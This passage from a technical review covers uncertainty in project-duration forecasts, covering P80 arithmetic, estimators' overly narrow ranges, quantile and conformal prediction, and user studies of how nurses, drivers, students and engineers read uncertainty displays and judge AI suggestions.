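P80 durations can't be added the way means can. Each of the four activities has a P80 of about 12.4 days, for a sum of nearly 50 days, but the P80 of the sequence is 47 days because all four rarely run late together. For activities in parallel, the individual P80s understate the time needed to finish them all with the same confidence.

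### Parallel tasks and correlated delays

If three independent tasks run in parallel, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the next stage needs all three, that stage has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of starting on time. A reviewer who checked the tasks one at a time might find nothing alarming, although the next stage is almost as likely to start late as on time. For the next stage to have an 80% chance of starting on time, each task would need about a 93% chance of finishing on time. With ten parallel tasks at 80%, the chance that all finish on time is 11%.

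Parallel work also pushes back the average finish date. If two independent tasks each take 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days, the later one finishes after about 21.7 days on average. A critical path calculation would give 20 days.

These figures change if delays are correlated, as they are when a wet month or a shortage of welders holds up several tasks at once. In the extreme case, the three parallel tasks are always late together, and the chance that all are on time is 80% instead of 51%.

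Positive correlation between the durations of sequential tasks widens the range for their total, because overruns are less often offset by tasks that finish early. For example, 25 sequential tasks, each with a three-point estimate of 8, 10 and 18 days, take 275 days on average. The standard deviation of the total is 8.3 days if the tasks are independent, but 23.9 days if every pair has a correlation of 0.3, which moves the P80 from day 282 to day 295. A simulation that draws each duration independently will therefore give too narrow a range for a long chain of correlated tasks. Mirjalili and colleagues also assume independence in their learned model, but acknowledge that optimism across a whole project would produce correlated errors.

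### How good are the ranges that people supply?

Someone has to provide the optimistic and pessimistic durations, and people tend to set them much too close together. The evidence for this comes from software development and concerns effort in work-hours, which is related to calendar time but not the same. For *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) searched more than 100 industrial projects at six organisations and found three in which developers had given a minimum and maximum effort for each activity and later logged the actual effort in a comparable form.

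In those three projects, the actual effort fell within the estimated range for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. The developers had not stated a probability for the ranges, but they meant effort outside them to be very unlikely. In 13 student projects with explicit 90% ranges, the figure was 62%.

The width of a range was also a poor guide to the size of the error. In the industrial projects, the median width was 51% of the estimate when the range contained the actual effort and 54% when it didn't. A planner could still improve coverage by widening every range by the same factor, but the ranges might then be too wide to be useful. In one project, the average width would have had to increase from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate for the ranges to contain 90% of the outcomes.

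People may hardly take the stated probability into account when they give a range. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students for a range of effort on the same programming task, giving each student a single confidence level of 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate at 50% and 0.7 times at each of the other levels. If the 50% ranges were the right width, the 99% ranges should have been almost four times as wide. The researchers think students asked for a 50% and a 99% range at once would probably have given different widths.

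Professionals did no better on a full project. Twenty of them read the specification of a completed project and gave a 90% range for its total effort, which had been about 2,400 hours. Only two of the ranges contained that figure. The project's leader reported no exceptional problems, but a single unusually slow project could still have caused all the misses, so the result doesn't measure long-run coverage. Ranges may be narrow partly for social reasons. One developer said a very wide range would look like incompetence, and 35 of 37 professionals in another test preferred an estimator whose ranges were too narrow.

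Changing the question put to the estimator helps. In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, Jørgensen (2004) proposed that someone else choose an effort value and the estimator give the probability of exceeding it. For example, a manager might ask how likely a task is to take more than twice the estimated effort.

He tested this at two Norwegian software companies, which randomly assigned 70 projects to the two ways of asking. In 47 projects, estimators gave a minimum and maximum effort at 90% confidence, and the ranges contained the actual effort 74% of the time. In the other 23, estimators gave one probability that the effort would be more than half the estimate and another that it would be less than double. They were 88% confident on average and right 87% of the time. This second sample is small, but easier work doesn't explain the result, because these projects had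 larger estimation errors on average (36% against 22%).

An earlier experiment with 29 professionals tested whether feedback could have the same effect. They estimated the effort for 10 training projects and then 30 tasks, and learned the actual effort after each one. Half gave 90% ranges, and the other half gave the probability that the actual effort would be between 50% and 200% of their estimate.

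| Tasks | 90% ranges: share containing the actual effort | Fixed ranges: average stated probability | Fixed ranges: share containing the actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 81% | 71% | 73% |

Feedback improved the 90% ranges, but they were still too narrow after 40 estimates. Few project planners get feedback that often or that quickly.

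Jørgensen offers two explanations for the better answers. The first is that an estimator can easily recall how many past jobs took twice as long as expected, but to find a 90% limit they must rank past errors and apply the right one to the new job. The second is that nobody can judge an estimator's skill by the width of a range someone else chose.

However, the new question improved only calibration. In the company study, estimators became more realistic about their projects overall, but no better at telling which estimates would be far off. The correlation between stated uncertainty and actual estimation error had a magnitude of 0.26 with either question.

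A simulation can be badly misleading if its input ranges are too narrow. Suppose a planner gives low, most likely and high estimates of 9, 10 and 13 days for each of four consecutive activities, when realistic estimates would be 8, 10 and 18. The simulated P80 for all four will be 42.5 days, and 10,000 runs will calculate that figure very precisely. But the real chance of finishing within 42.5 days is about 32%.

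### Forecasts learned from past projects

A model trained on completed projects uses recorded durations instead of people's guesses about the extremes. Ordinary regression predicts the average duration, while quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile, such as the duration that 90% of similar projects would not exceed.

To do this, it minimises the pinball loss, which penalises late and early finishes differently. For a predicted duration q, an actual duration y and a target share τ:

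loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.9, each day a project runs past the prediction adds 0.9 to the loss, and each day it finishes ahead adds 0.1. Suppose 80 of 100 similar projects finish before the predicted duration. Adding a day to the prediction adds 0.1 to the loss for each of those 80, or 8, but removes 0.9 for each of the other 20, or 18. Training therefore increases the prediction. The amounts added and removed are equal, at 9 each, when 90 projects finish before the predicted duration.

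*Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) suggests fitting the 5th and 95th percentiles of flight delay to get a 90% interval. It also trains a separate model for the chance that a delay exceeds each threshold from 0 to 60 minutes, in steps of five. This is the automated equivalent of Jørgensen's question, and the estimated probabilities together give a full distribution of delays.

Quantile regression doesn't assume a bell curve, and it can give wider ranges to types of project that vary more. But percentiles fitted to limited data can be miscalibrated, as *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) notes in a study of materials. The usual remedy is the conformal procedure used for design predictions, with a different measure of error. Here, the error is how far each held-out project's duration fell outside its predicted range, counted as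 negative if it fell inside. If the chosen error is 6 days, a predicted range of 100 to 130 days becomes 94 to 136. A negative error would narrow the range.

*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that these intervals can be much shorter than ones based on a single typical error if the model has learned which cases vary more. To learn this, the model needs enough past cases, which projects rarely have.

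### Few, dissimilar and changing projects

In *Automated machine learning pipeline for robust project cost and duration forecasting*, Ottaviani, Ballesteros-Pérez and Narbaev (2025) used records of 50 real construction projects, which is a large collection for this field. They list 14 earlier studies that used a stated number of real projects, and 12 of those had 15 or fewer. Calibrating a 95% range requires at least 19 held-out projects, so 15 would be too few even if the model needed none for training. A 90% range requires only nine, but even with 19, its long-run coverage would vary with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so its actual coverage could easily be 84%.

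Regular progress reports don't solve this problem. Ottaviani and colleagues derived 19 records from each of 50 projects, at stages from 5% to 95% complete, but the resulting 950 records still included only 50 final durations. They therefore tested each model on a project whose records were all excluded from its training data. Splitting the records at random would have let the models train on other stages of the projects used to test them.

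The projects also differ greatly, with budgets from about €23,000 to €62 million, planned durations from 50 to 850 days, and from 10 to 252 activities. Few of the 50 would closely resemble a new hospital or bridge, so average coverage across the collection would be a poor guide to coverage for either.

Finally, conditions can change before outcomes arrive. By the time a two-year project ends and its forecast can be tested, suppliers and working practices may have changed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies forecasts whose outcomes arrive late, and warns that good overall coverage can hide long periods of poor coverage. It looks for such periods in windows of 100 and 250 outcomes, far more than the 50 projects could provide. *Design of an Iterative Deep Context Embedding and RII-Fused Evidential Framework*, a preprint on construction delays, combines conformal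 intervals with a check for whether new projects have drifted away from the old ones. This kind of check can alert a planner that the stated coverage may no longer apply, but it can't supply the missing data.

### What coverage do learned schedule forecasts achieve?

Studies of project duration rarely measure coverage, which is how often the actual value falls within the forecast interval. Mirjalili and colleagues measured it for a graph neural network, a model that passes information between linked activities. On synthetic projects with 20 to 500 activities, the network's 90% intervals contained the actual values 89.7% to 90.4% of the time. Coverage was 78.5% to 84.2% for models that ignored the links.

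This is weak evidence about real schedules. The researchers generated the projects from formulas, and they acknowledge that the formulas may not capture changes of scope, rework or bad weather. In their main results, they report only average errors for the benchmark datasets, which include real software projects. The preprint also has a placeholder where the link to its code should be, which makes the results harder to check. Because the model predicts individual activities and treats their errors as independent, good coverage for activities wouldn't guarantee good coverage for the finish date.

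Other papers on project duration report only average errors. Ottaviani and colleagues compared 30 learning methods on their 50 projects. The best had a mean absolute error of 12.5% of the planned duration, against 12.7% for a simple formula that assumes the remaining work will go to plan. A planner can't work out from an average error of 12.5% which date the project has an 80% chance of meeting. The errors were probably also lopsided, since 34 of the projects took longer than planned and none took less time. The figures are coarse too, because the dataset measures overruns in reporting periods and some projects had only three, so one extra period counts as a 33% overrun.

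Scoring forecasts by their average error can even reward overconfidence. Khoshkonesh and colleagues revise each activity's distribution as progress reports arrive and simulate the project again. On simulated projects with about 120 activities, this cut the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, from 25.5 to 12.4. But they calculate the error across all the simulated finish dates, so it combines the forecast's bias with its spread. A forecaster could therefore always get a better score by replacing an honest range with its mean. The result suggests that progress reports make forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't establish that the narrower ranges are wide enough.

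This habit is common in the field. *Artificial Intelligence for Intelligent Forecasting in Project Time Estimation* (2026), a review of 354 publications, compares methods using measures such as mean square error and mean absolute error.

The evidence is better for related tasks that have more data. *Uncertainty-Aware Delivery Delay Duration Prediction via Multi-Task Deep Learning* (2026) used shipment records covering more than 190,000 destinations, and reports that its method had higher coverage and narrower intervals than the methods it was compared with. *Mind the Long Tail* (2026) tested whether uncertainty helps identify badly delayed cases in business processes. In one dataset, a baseline model found 1 of 175 such cases, and a model that used uncertainty measures found 132. The value of that gain also depends on how many normal cases the model wrongly flagged. The gain can't be attributed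 to interval width alone, because the model also used predicted remaining time and elapsed time.

### Errors of logic

Simulated ranges describe how long the listed activities might take in the listed order. They don't account for errors in the list or the order. Suppose the four-activity sequence omits a weld inspection that takes 10 days. The work will take 54 days on average, and the chance of finishing by the simulated P80 of 47 days is below 2%. The omission has no effect on the simulated range, and running more simulations won't change that.

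A wrong dependency has a similar effect. If a schedule has two 10-day lifts running in parallel but the site has only one crane, the lifts will take 20 days, not 10. The finish date can therefore be wrong even if both duration estimates are exact. An AI system that drafts the schedule can make either mistake, and careful ranges on its durations wouldn't reveal it.

The simulation used by Khoshkonesh and colleagues takes the network of task dependencies as an input, and Mirjalili and colleagues say their model assumes a fixed network. When Mirjalili and colleagues added 10% false dependencies to their synthetic projects, the prediction error rose by 4.1% and the calibration error rose from 3.8% to 5.3%, so the stated uncertainty was less reliable when the schedule's logic was wrong.

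Omitted work may explain some of the optimism in the software study. Jørgensen and colleagues found no tendency to underestimate individual activities in the industrial projects. But when the 20 professionals estimated a whole project that actually took 2,400 hours, every one of their best estimates was too low. The developers, who broke the work down in most detail, had a median estimate of 660 hours, and none of their ranges contained the actual figure. The managers responsible for contracts and customers had a median of 1,550 hours, and two of their five ranges contained it. The researchers suggest that detailed breakdowns left out activities that a broader comparison with past projects would have included. This is plausible, but the activity and whole-project estimates came from different people and projects, and there were only five people in each role.

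A forecast learned from completed projects can allow for a typical amount of forgotten work, because the recorded durations include it, so its finish date may be realistic even if the schedule is incomplete. But it can't show that a schedule is missing a specific step, such as an inspection. The models that Ottaviani and colleagues tested use measures of time, cost and progress, so two schedules with the same figures would get the same forecast even if one lacked a step. A reviewer has to compare the schedule with the work itself to find what is missing.

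## Do planners understand and use the uncertainty they are shown?

A range around a forecast can help planners only if they know what it means. Software usually shows the range as a shaded band, a pair of dates or a short written warning. There is little direct evidence on how professional planners read these displays. In the closest test, hospital staff often misread the shaded band.

### Nurse schedules with and without bands

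Ward managers usually draw up shift plans four to ten weeks ahead. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that gives them a 30-day forecast. For each early, late and night shift, it predicts how many nurses the patients will need and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent. It compares these figures with the current plan and highlights days with too many or too few nurses.

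The researchers tested three versions with 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who draw up such plans, and four were registered nurses.

- The plain version drew each forecast as a single line.
- The band version put a shaded 95% prediction interval around the line. An info button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.
- The history version had the same bands, plus a view comparing a week and a half of the previous month's forecasts with what actually happened.

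Everyone used all three. With each one, they answered questions about the late shifts from 10 to 20 March, such as which days had the lowest care demand. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the days named that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct days that the person named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if the only correct answer is 12 March and someone names both 12 and 15 March, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, where 1 is a perfect score.

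| Question | Plain | Band | Band and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are staff absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the care demand forecast least uncertain? | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

People could read the forecasts but not the uncertainty. The lowest score was 0.28, which is about what the group would score if four or five of the 16 people answered correctly and the rest got the question entirely wrong.

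Participants thought aloud as they worked, which made their main mistake easy to identify. When asked for the most or least uncertain day, they often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of comparing its width from day to day. Suppose the forecast for Tuesday is 7 nurses, with a band from 6.5 to 7.5, and the forecast for Thursday is 5 nurses, with a band from 3 to 7. Thursday is much less certain, but someone looking for the highest point would choose Tuesday, and might then double-check Tuesday's forecast instead of Thursday's.

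Some people also confused the band with the forecast. One asked how the forecast differed from the forecast uncertainty. People who had read the explanatory note still made these mistakes, so a correct one-sentence instruction was not enough to prevent them.

The history version may have helped with one question. Average recall for the most uncertain absence forecast rose from 0.44 with the band version to 0.75 with the history version, which would fit a single correct day named by 7 people and then by 12. Precision was still only 0.40, so people also named many wrong days. Practice could explain the rise, because everyone used the history version last, after they had already answered the same kind of question. It came last because it would have revealed the bands to people who had not yet tried the band version. The rise was also the only significant result among 15 comparisons of precision,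 recall and F1, and one in 15 could easily arise by chance. On the other uncertainty question, the average score went down.

Participants had near-perfect scores for finding days that needed action, but the interface highlighted those days, so they could answer by reading off the highlights. If a bad forecast had caused the wrong day to be highlighted, anyone who copied the highlight would presumably have answered wrongly. The scores therefore show that the tool presented its conclusion clearly, but not whether anyone would have questioned it.

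### Lower confidence without better judgment

After using each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Confidence averaged 5.00 with the plain version and 3.94 with the band version, a statistically significant difference. It averaged 4.44 with the history version, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

A drop in confidence can be good, because a planner should be less sure of a decision based on an uncertain forecast. But confusion could have lowered people's ratings just as easily as a better understanding of the forecast. Confidence had no significant relationship with how well they answered the questions, and most of them had misread the band.

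We also cannot tell how confident they should have been. A trained model produced the forecasts, but the researchers drew the 95% bands by hand to suit the questions. The bands therefore had no measured coverage, and a wide band was no evidence that the forecast was more likely to be wrong. This does not matter much for testing whether people can find the widest band, but it means the study cannot test whether the bands made people doubtful in the right places.

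Trust in the system hardly changed. On a standard questionnaire, it averaged 4.97 for the plain version, 4.80 with bands, and 5.00 with bands and history. A study of 16 people could have missed a moderate effect, but the contrast with the confidence ratings suggests that people were less sure of their own decisions without losing trust in the tool.

Many participants didn't see what they were supposed to do about uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues counted 44 comments about the bands or the note explaining them, of which 23 were negative and only five positive. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another said that being told the program was uncertain was not much use to a shift planner. But the same person made the sensible suggestion of planning a buffer of extra staff on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

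The researchers conclude that displays should suggest such responses directly, and that colour-coded risk categories or written warnings might work better than bands. These ideas are reasonable, but the study didn't test them. The researchers acknowledge that earlier studies found people could understand prediction intervals without explanation, and that intervals could increase their confidence. The hospital results may therefore depend on the staff, the task or this particular chart. The invented ward data, which didn't always match the size or rules of the participants' own wards, may have added to the confusion.

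### Explanations and where people looked

The same 16 people did a separate task on AI advice. The prototype proposed six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift had too many staff, and participants accepted or declined each one. In one version, each proposal came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and in the other it came without one. The task tested explanations rather than uncertainty, but it also measured whether people look at the plan they are approving, which is important for error detection.

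Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were significant. People accepted an average of 4.50 of the six proposals with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence was also about the same in both cases.

Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations partly replaced people's own checking, by reassuring them instead of giving them something to evaluate. That is a real risk, but the evidence for it is indirect. An explanation adds text to read, so the advice would take up a larger share of viewing time even if people checked the schedule just as carefully. Average time on the schedule fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but it varied so much between people that the researchers don't claim a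 reliable change.

Acceptance doesn't settle the question either, because the study didn't score whether each decision to accept or decline was correct, and it planted no errors in the forecasts or the advice. More confident participants accepted fewer proposals, which might mean that they relied more on their own knowledge, but it isn't known whether they declined the right ones.

Most participants who engaged with the explanations liked them. Several said they would be more willing to act on the advice, but their actual acceptance rate doesn't support this.

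### Ranges and hedges over a week of driving

A week-long field study of 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers in four American cities found that showing earnings estimates as ranges could increase trust rather than reduce confidence. The drivers mostly chose their own hours, and an AI tool recommended when to drive and estimated what they would earn. The study therefore tested uncertainty about earnings, not about how long work would take.

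The study compared four versions of the tool, with 12 to 14 drivers in each group. The basic version gave a single estimate of earnings. The second broke the estimate down by day, which added detail but no information about uncertainty. The third gave a range from pessimistic to optimistic earnings, and the fourth combined this range with hedged wording meant to make drivers consider where the uncertainty came from.

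Before the drivers acted on any recommendation, their average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with the basic version, 3.63 with the daily breakdown, 4.18 with ranges, and 3.37 with ranges and hedging. The increase with ranges was significant, and so was the difference between ranges with and without hedging. Drivers may have found a range more believable than a single number because they already knew that earnings varied.

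The effects over the following week were weaker. Each day, drivers rated their trust and said whether they intended to rely on the tool more, less or about the same the next day. Trust grew 0.10 points a day faster with ranges than with the basic version, and willingness to rely also trended better, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance. With the daily breakdown, trust showed a statistically significant upward trend, but the researchers considered it too small and irregular to matter in practice. The breakdown didn't improve willingness to rely.

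Hedging appeared to cancel the benefit of ranges. Neither trust nor willingness to rely differed significantly between the hedged version and the basic one. Willingness to rely was measured on a scale from −1 (less tomorrow) to 1 (more tomorrow). On the sixth day, it averaged −0.18 among the 11 drivers who finished the week with hedged ranges and 0.71 among the 7 who finished with plain ranges. However, these groups were small, and the versions did not differ significantly on any other day.

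Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Eleven of the 12 drivers with hedged ranges completed the week, compared with 7 of the 12 with plain ranges and 6 of the 13 with the basic version. If hedging had put drivers off the tool, more of them would probably have left. The drivers who stayed in the plain-range group may also have been the ones who liked the tool most. The evidence that ranges improved first impressions is therefore stronger than the evidence that hedging later did harm. Experiments on hedged chatbot answers test the effect of wording more directly.

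In interviews with seven of the drivers, all four who had seen ranges liked them. But one driver who usually earned more than the tool's average treated that average as his low estimate, and another dismissed the low end because he thought nobody would work for so little. The low figures could have come from drivers with different habits, and the hedging was meant to make drivers consider such possibilities.

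The study measured drivers' trust, not their error detection, and the interviews suggest that trust was a poor indicator of whether they noticed errors. Most of the seven drivers interviewed could not recall, until prompted, whether their earnings had differed much from the tool's estimates. Drivers who don't remember how far off yesterday's estimate was can't use it to judge today's. On the first day, drivers who thought the estimate had been accurate trusted the tool more, but this relationship weakened over the week.

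### Seeing how much a task can move

Project planners often need to know how much later a task can start or how much longer it can take. A conventional PERT chart shows each task as a box listing its earliest and latest start, earliest and latest finish, and minimum and maximum duration, with arrows connecting it to other tasks. The planner has to subtract one value from another to find out how far a task can move.

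PlanningLines draws the same six values along a calendar. Two black caps mark the periods in which a task may start and finish, and two bars between them show its minimum and maximum duration. The planner can imagine the bars sliding between the caps, so a tight fit means the task's dates can shift only a little.

Biffl, Thurnher and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical investigation on the Visualization of Temporal Uncertainties in Software Engineering*, tested the two types of chart on 48 graduate students, most of whom already knew PERT charts. After a tutorial on both types, each student answered questions about one project using one type of chart, then about a different project using the other. The researchers recorded how long the students took to answer and what share of their answers were wrong.

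| Type of question | Round | PERT: time | PlanningLines: time | PERT: mistakes | PlanningLines: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of single tasks | 1 | 6.7 min | 8.3 min | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| Same | 2 | 4.5 min | 6.5 min | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| Uncertainty in timing | 1 | 9.5 min | 7.3 min | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Same | 2 | 7.1 min | 5.3 min | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Students judged uncertainty better with PlanningLines than with PERT charts. They were significantly faster in both rounds, by about two minutes, and made significantly fewer mistakes in the second. But PlanningLines was worse for looking up the details of a single task, perhaps because students had to trace the bars to a distant calendar scale. Biffl and colleagues suggest using PERT charts to enter and change exact values, and PlanningLines to find risky parts of the plan.

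These students read uncertainty much more accurately than the hospital staff did, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the questions and scoring differed. Training may be part of the reason, since the students had practised on small examples and discussed typical beginners' mistakes, whereas the hospital staff had a general video tutorial and a written note. The students were also studying computing and had often taken courses on project management. Professional planners might not do as well with the same charts.

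Several of the experiment's researchers had helped introduce PlanningLines, although they say colleagues who hadn't developed it carried out the evaluation. PlanningLines reduced mistakes only slightly in absolute terms, by about two in every 100 answers.

PlanningLines doesn't show probabilities. If a task could take 8 to 18 days, a planner can see both limits but not how likely the task is to take 18 days. She also can't see whether someone set the limits too close together, as the software developers in Jørgensen's studies usually did. Everyone in the experiment worked from correct charts, and the questions were only about what the charts contained, so a planner could answer all of them correctly from a chart whose maximum durations were far too short.

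### Dots, curves and intervals

A planner deciding whether to extend a crane hire needs the probability that the frame will still be unfinished when the hire ends. A quantile dotplot divides a forecast into equally likely outcomes and draws each as a dot along a timeline, stacking dots where outcomes are close together. The planner can estimate the probability by counting the dots that fall after the end of the hire and dividing by the total.

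The steel frame has a 90% range from 3 March to 18 April, and the crane hire ends on 31 March. In a plot of 20 dots, each dot represents a 5% chance, so one would lie before 3 March and one after 18 April. If five dots lie after 31 March, the chance of needing the crane for longer is 25%. From the range alone, the planner can see that an overrun is possible, but she has to guess whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

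In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested whether showing people uncertainty leads to better decisions. In an online experiment, people used a simulated phone app to decide when to catch a bus. The app showed either a single predicted arrival time or one of several displays of its uncertainty, including text, intervals, dotplots and probability curves. After each decision, a random draw determined when the bus arrived. Participants could earn more by waiting less at the stop, so the researchers could compare their choices with the most profitable strategy.

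People who saw a plot of 50 dots made choices with an expected payoff of 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information (95% confidence interval: 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. The gain is modest because people who saw only a predicted time already achieved about 92%, but it was a gain in the quality of decisions, not just in trust in the app.

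Cumulative distribution plots did almost as well. These are rising curves that show the probability that the bus will have arrived by each time. They did better than simple intervals and the more familiar probability density curve, in which the area under part of the curve represents the probability. This was somewhat surprising because earlier researchers had thought the public would find cumulative plots hard to understand.

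Fernandes and colleagues think that dotplots and cumulative curves worked well because they let people estimate probabilities more accurately. The results for text fit this explanation, since the effect of the text displays depended on which probability they stated. A statement that a bus has an 80% chance of arriving at least five minutes from now is more useful to someone who needs five minutes to reach the stop than to someone who needs eight. A planner has the same problem with a P80 finish date if her contract has a different deadline.

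With the best displays, the average quality of decisions also improved with practice, by about 5 percentage points during the experiment, as people saw the results of their earlier choices. Bus passengers can get such feedback every day, but a construction planner may wait a year to learn whether a finish date was realistic. Training on completed projects might provide some of this practice, although the bus experiment didn't test that.

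In an earlier trial, the app also showed notes saying that a bus was running behind its timetable. The forecast already took lateness into account, but some participants treated the notes as an extra sign of uncertainty. The researchers removed the notes before the main experiment.

### Which displays can people read?

People read uncertainty most reliably when the display closely matched the question they had to answer. Dotplots and cumulative curves suit questions about the chance of meeting a deadline, and PlanningLines suit questions about how far a task can move. Exact dates are easier to read as numbers. The evidence is weakest for shaded bands around a line that rises and falls, where a planner has to ignore the height of the band and judge only its width.

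This could explain some of the difference between the hospital and bus results. A dotplot of one arrival time has no separate forecast line to confuse with the uncertainty, and a passenger doesn't have to compare the widths of bands on 11 days. But the tasks, the participants and the amount of practice also differed, so the results don't prove that dotplots would have solved the hospital staff's problem. A schedule with hundreds of tasks also may not have room for a dotplot of each one. A planner might instead use a list that ranks tasks by the width of their range, and open a dotplot for those that matter most.

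### From reading a forecast to finding a bad one

Suppose a planner receives 100 shift forecasts, 20 of which are badly wrong, and has time to recheck 30. If 14 of the bad forecasts are among the 30 with the widest uncertainty bands, a planner who reads the bands correctly will recheck all 14. If she misreads the bands and rechecks the 30 forecasts with the highest peaks, and errors are no more common on busy shifts than on quiet ones, she will recheck only about six bad forecasts. She would do as well by picking 30 at random, so she gets no benefit from the bands.

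However, if the bands' width is unrelated to the errors, even a planner who reads every width perfectly will find only about six errors.

She may also recheck a bad forecast and still miss the error. To recognise it, she needs something to compare the forecast with, such as planned admissions, holiday requests or a simple count of beds. If she recognises half of the errors in the forecasts she rechecks, she will catch seven of the 20 bad forecasts with the informative bands, or 35%.

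The bus experiment measured how well people used the forecast, not whether they noticed when it was wrong. A range can be narrow even when an input is wrong or missing, as with the wrong wind load in a design prediction. For example, a ward may be about to take patients from another ward that is closing for repairs, and the model may have no record of this. A planner who correctly reads a narrow band around a low forecast will then have less reason to question the forecast.

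She could still catch the error without the band if she knew about the closure. In the hospital study, one participant asked why the tool predicted more staff absences on 16 March, and nine wanted an explanation of the forecasts. Such questions could uncover a missing or incorrect input. But an explanation would have to prompt planners to check it against the admissions list or the schedule, and in the advice task, people given explanations spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule.

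## How well do engineers judge AI design suggestions that may be wrong?

In the best available test, engineering students rejected most of the wrong AI design suggestions, but also about a quarter of the correct ones. The evidence comes from experiments with jet engine brackets, drones and trusses. As far as their published study designs show, none of these experiments varied the uncertainty shown to participants. They measure how people judge AI designs without ranges or flags, so their results are a baseline for uncertainty displays to improve on.

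### Choosing between jet engine brackets

In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) ran two experiments with 90 people in total. Nearly all were students, and everyone had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. Each person saw 30 pairs of brackets for lifting a jet engine and picked the better one in each pair. The screen showed each bracket in 3D, a map of how it deformed under load, and a graph of its mass and largest displacement. It also marked one bracket in each pair as the model's suggestion. The instructions warned that suggestions "may not always be right", but nothing marked any particular suggestion as doubtful.

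The suggestions did not come from a real model. The researchers sorted 381 bracket designs from a public competition into layers. The top layer held the Pareto-optimal designs, meaning those that no other design could beat on one objective without losing on another. They removed that layer, found the Pareto-optimal designs among the rest, and continued until every design had a layer. They counted a bracket as better if it was in a higher layer.

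The stated proportions work out to 15 correct suggestions, 6 wrong ones, and 9 arbitrary ones, where both brackets were in the same layer and the model picked one at random. Excluding the arbitrary suggestions, the model was right 71% of the time.

The first experiment had 33 participants and two design objectives, low mass and low displacement. The second added manufacturing time as a third objective and had 57 participants, some of whom also saw an example meant to explain each suggestion. The table gives the median participant's results.

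| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions followed | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Correct and wrong suggestions followed, combined | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Arbitrary suggestions followed | 78% | 45% | 44% |
| Better bracket chosen | 76% | 76% | 75% |

With two objectives, these figures correspond to a participant who follows 11 of the 15 correct suggestions and 1 of the 6 wrong ones, and so chooses the better bracket 16 times out of 21. Following every suggestion would have given 15. The participant avoids five errors by rejecting wrong suggestions but makes four by rejecting correct ones.

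The catch rate is therefore 83% and the false rejection rate 27%, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. This d′ is rough because it combines two medians. Nandy and colleagues also didn't test how people chose without suggestions, so a participant who rejected a wrong suggestion may simply have preferred the other bracket already.

### Was it a mistake to reject so much correct advice?

Nandy and colleagues describe the results as underuse of the model. Someone who always chose the better bracket would have followed 71% of the correct and wrong suggestions combined, but people followed significantly fewer in both experiments.

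Following more suggestions would have improved accuracy, but participants would have missed more of the wrong ones. If the signal detection model from earlier fits, a participant with the same d′ who rejected suggestions less readily could have chosen the better bracket about 17 times out of 21 instead of 16, but would have caught only three or four of the six wrong suggestions instead of five. If a bad bracket could fail in use, an engineer might reasonably prefer to reject more suggestions, even if some of them are good.

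Some of the "correct" suggestions were also debatable. A bracket in a higher layer can still be worse on one objective, for example if it is much lighter but bends more. The sorting treated the objectives as equally important, but some participants put strength first because the part was for an aircraft. People followed correct suggestions less often when the suggested bracket was lighter but deformed more. Some of these rejections look more like a disagreement about priorities than a failure to recognise good advice.

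The same problem could arise in any review of an AI design. A reviewer who weights the objectives differently from the model may reject a suggestion that is right by the model's weighting. A better estimate of the model's numerical error wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the reviewer would need to know how the model weighted the objectives.

People in the two-objective experiment seemed better at rejecting wrong suggestions than at accepting correct ones. The difference was significant when the researchers compared each participant's two rates, but not in a model of individual choices that allowed for differences between bracket pairs. The difference may have arisen just because the pairs with wrong suggestions were easier.

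### Two objectives or three

The number of objectives made the most difference when suggestions were arbitrary. With two objectives, people followed 78% of these suggestions, although neither bracket was better overall. With three objectives, they followed slightly under half, which was not significantly different from chance.

The participants' comments suggest why. In the two-objective experiment, one of the most accurate participants compared the ratio of weights with the ratio of deflections and consulted the model when the answer was unclear. In the three-objective experiment, another accurate participant used the third measure when the other two were close. People who had only two measures may have had only the model's suggestion to help them decide close cases.

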